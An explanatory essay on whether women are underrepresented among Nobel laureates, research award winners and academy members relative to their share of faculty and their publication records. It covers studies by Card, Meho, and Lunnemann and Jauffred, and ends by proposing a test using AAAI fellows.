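One study compared laureates with women's share of senior American faculty 15 years before each prize. Its model estimates α, a factor that multiplies the odds of a prize going to a woman. If α is 1, women win in proportion to their share of the faculty. If women are 10% of the faculty and α is 0.5, the chance that a given laureate is a woman falls from 10% to about 5%.

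The researchers estimated the probability that women were not at a disadvantage. It was almost zero in economics, whatever lag they assumed, and less than 4% in physics. It was higher in chemistry, at about 13% with a 15-year lag and 27% with a 20-year lag, partly because three women have won the chemistry prize since 2020. The chemistry result probably understates the gap, because the faculty data group chemistry with physics, which has fewer women. The researchers had no faculty data for the years before 1973, so they extended a fitted curve backwards.

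Women win fewer Nobel Prizes than their share of faculty would predict, but this does not show that the Nobel committees discriminate. Lunnemann and Jauffred cite figures in which women are 13% of nominees in medicine and 8% in chemistry, and conclude that the selection against women probably happens before nomination. The committees may still be partly responsible, because they decide whom to invite to nominate.

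In *The Matilda Effect in Science* (2012), Anne Lincoln and colleagues also found that men's share of research awards from 13 American scientific societies exceeded their share of nominees, although women's share of awards had grown over two decades. Lokman Meho reported in 2021 that women's share of 141 leading international research awards rose from 6% in 2001–2005 to 19% in 2016–2020, but women would still have needed almost 50% more awards to match their share of full professors. Neither comparison controls for candidates' publications and citations.

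### What counts as an equal record

*Gender Gaps at the Academies* (2023), by David Card and three other economists, compares how likely women and men with similar publications and citations were to be elected to two American honorary societies, the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It covers psychology, mathematics and economics. In the 1960s and 1970s women were less likely to be elected than men with similar records. By the 1990s their chances were about equal. Over the following two decades women became 3 to 15 times as likely to be elected as men with similar records.

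The strongest objection is that women and men with equal publication and citation counts may not have done equally good work. Card and colleagues had found signs that economics journals held women to a higher standard, so a woman with as many publications as a man might have produced better research. If readers also under-cite women, a woman with as many citations as a man has probably done more to earn them.

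However, the under-citation of women that Nakajima and colleagues measured in computer science, 6.3% overall and 18.1% at top-ranked conferences, is too small to explain a threefold advantage. If doubling the citation threshold leaves a quarter as many researchers above it, as is common among highly cited people, then correcting every woman's citations for the smaller gap would put about 14% more women above a given threshold. Correcting for the larger gap would put about 50% more above it.

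Academies may also be electing women whom they overlooked in earlier decades. If so, the advantage should shrink as they work through the backlog. Members may also give women some preference because they want a more balanced academy. Researchers cannot tell these motives apart using publication and citation records.

Bittmann and Bornmann compared women's share of all authors with their share of corresponding authors, who handle contact with the journal and often lead the work. They found that women were underrepresented among corresponding authors for most of the 20th century, but that this reversed in the past two decades everywhere except Asia. Corresponding authors are not always senior, so the reversal may not extend to prizes.

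For computing and AI honours, there are only raw counts and rough comparisons like those above. *Exploring Citation Diversity in Scholarly Literature* (2024), for example, covered 126 recent award winners in six disciplines and found no women among those in mathematics or computer science, but it did not compare the winners with eligible candidates. AAAI's public list of fellows would allow a test like Card's, comparing each new fellow with researchers of the same age and subfield who had similar records but were not elected.
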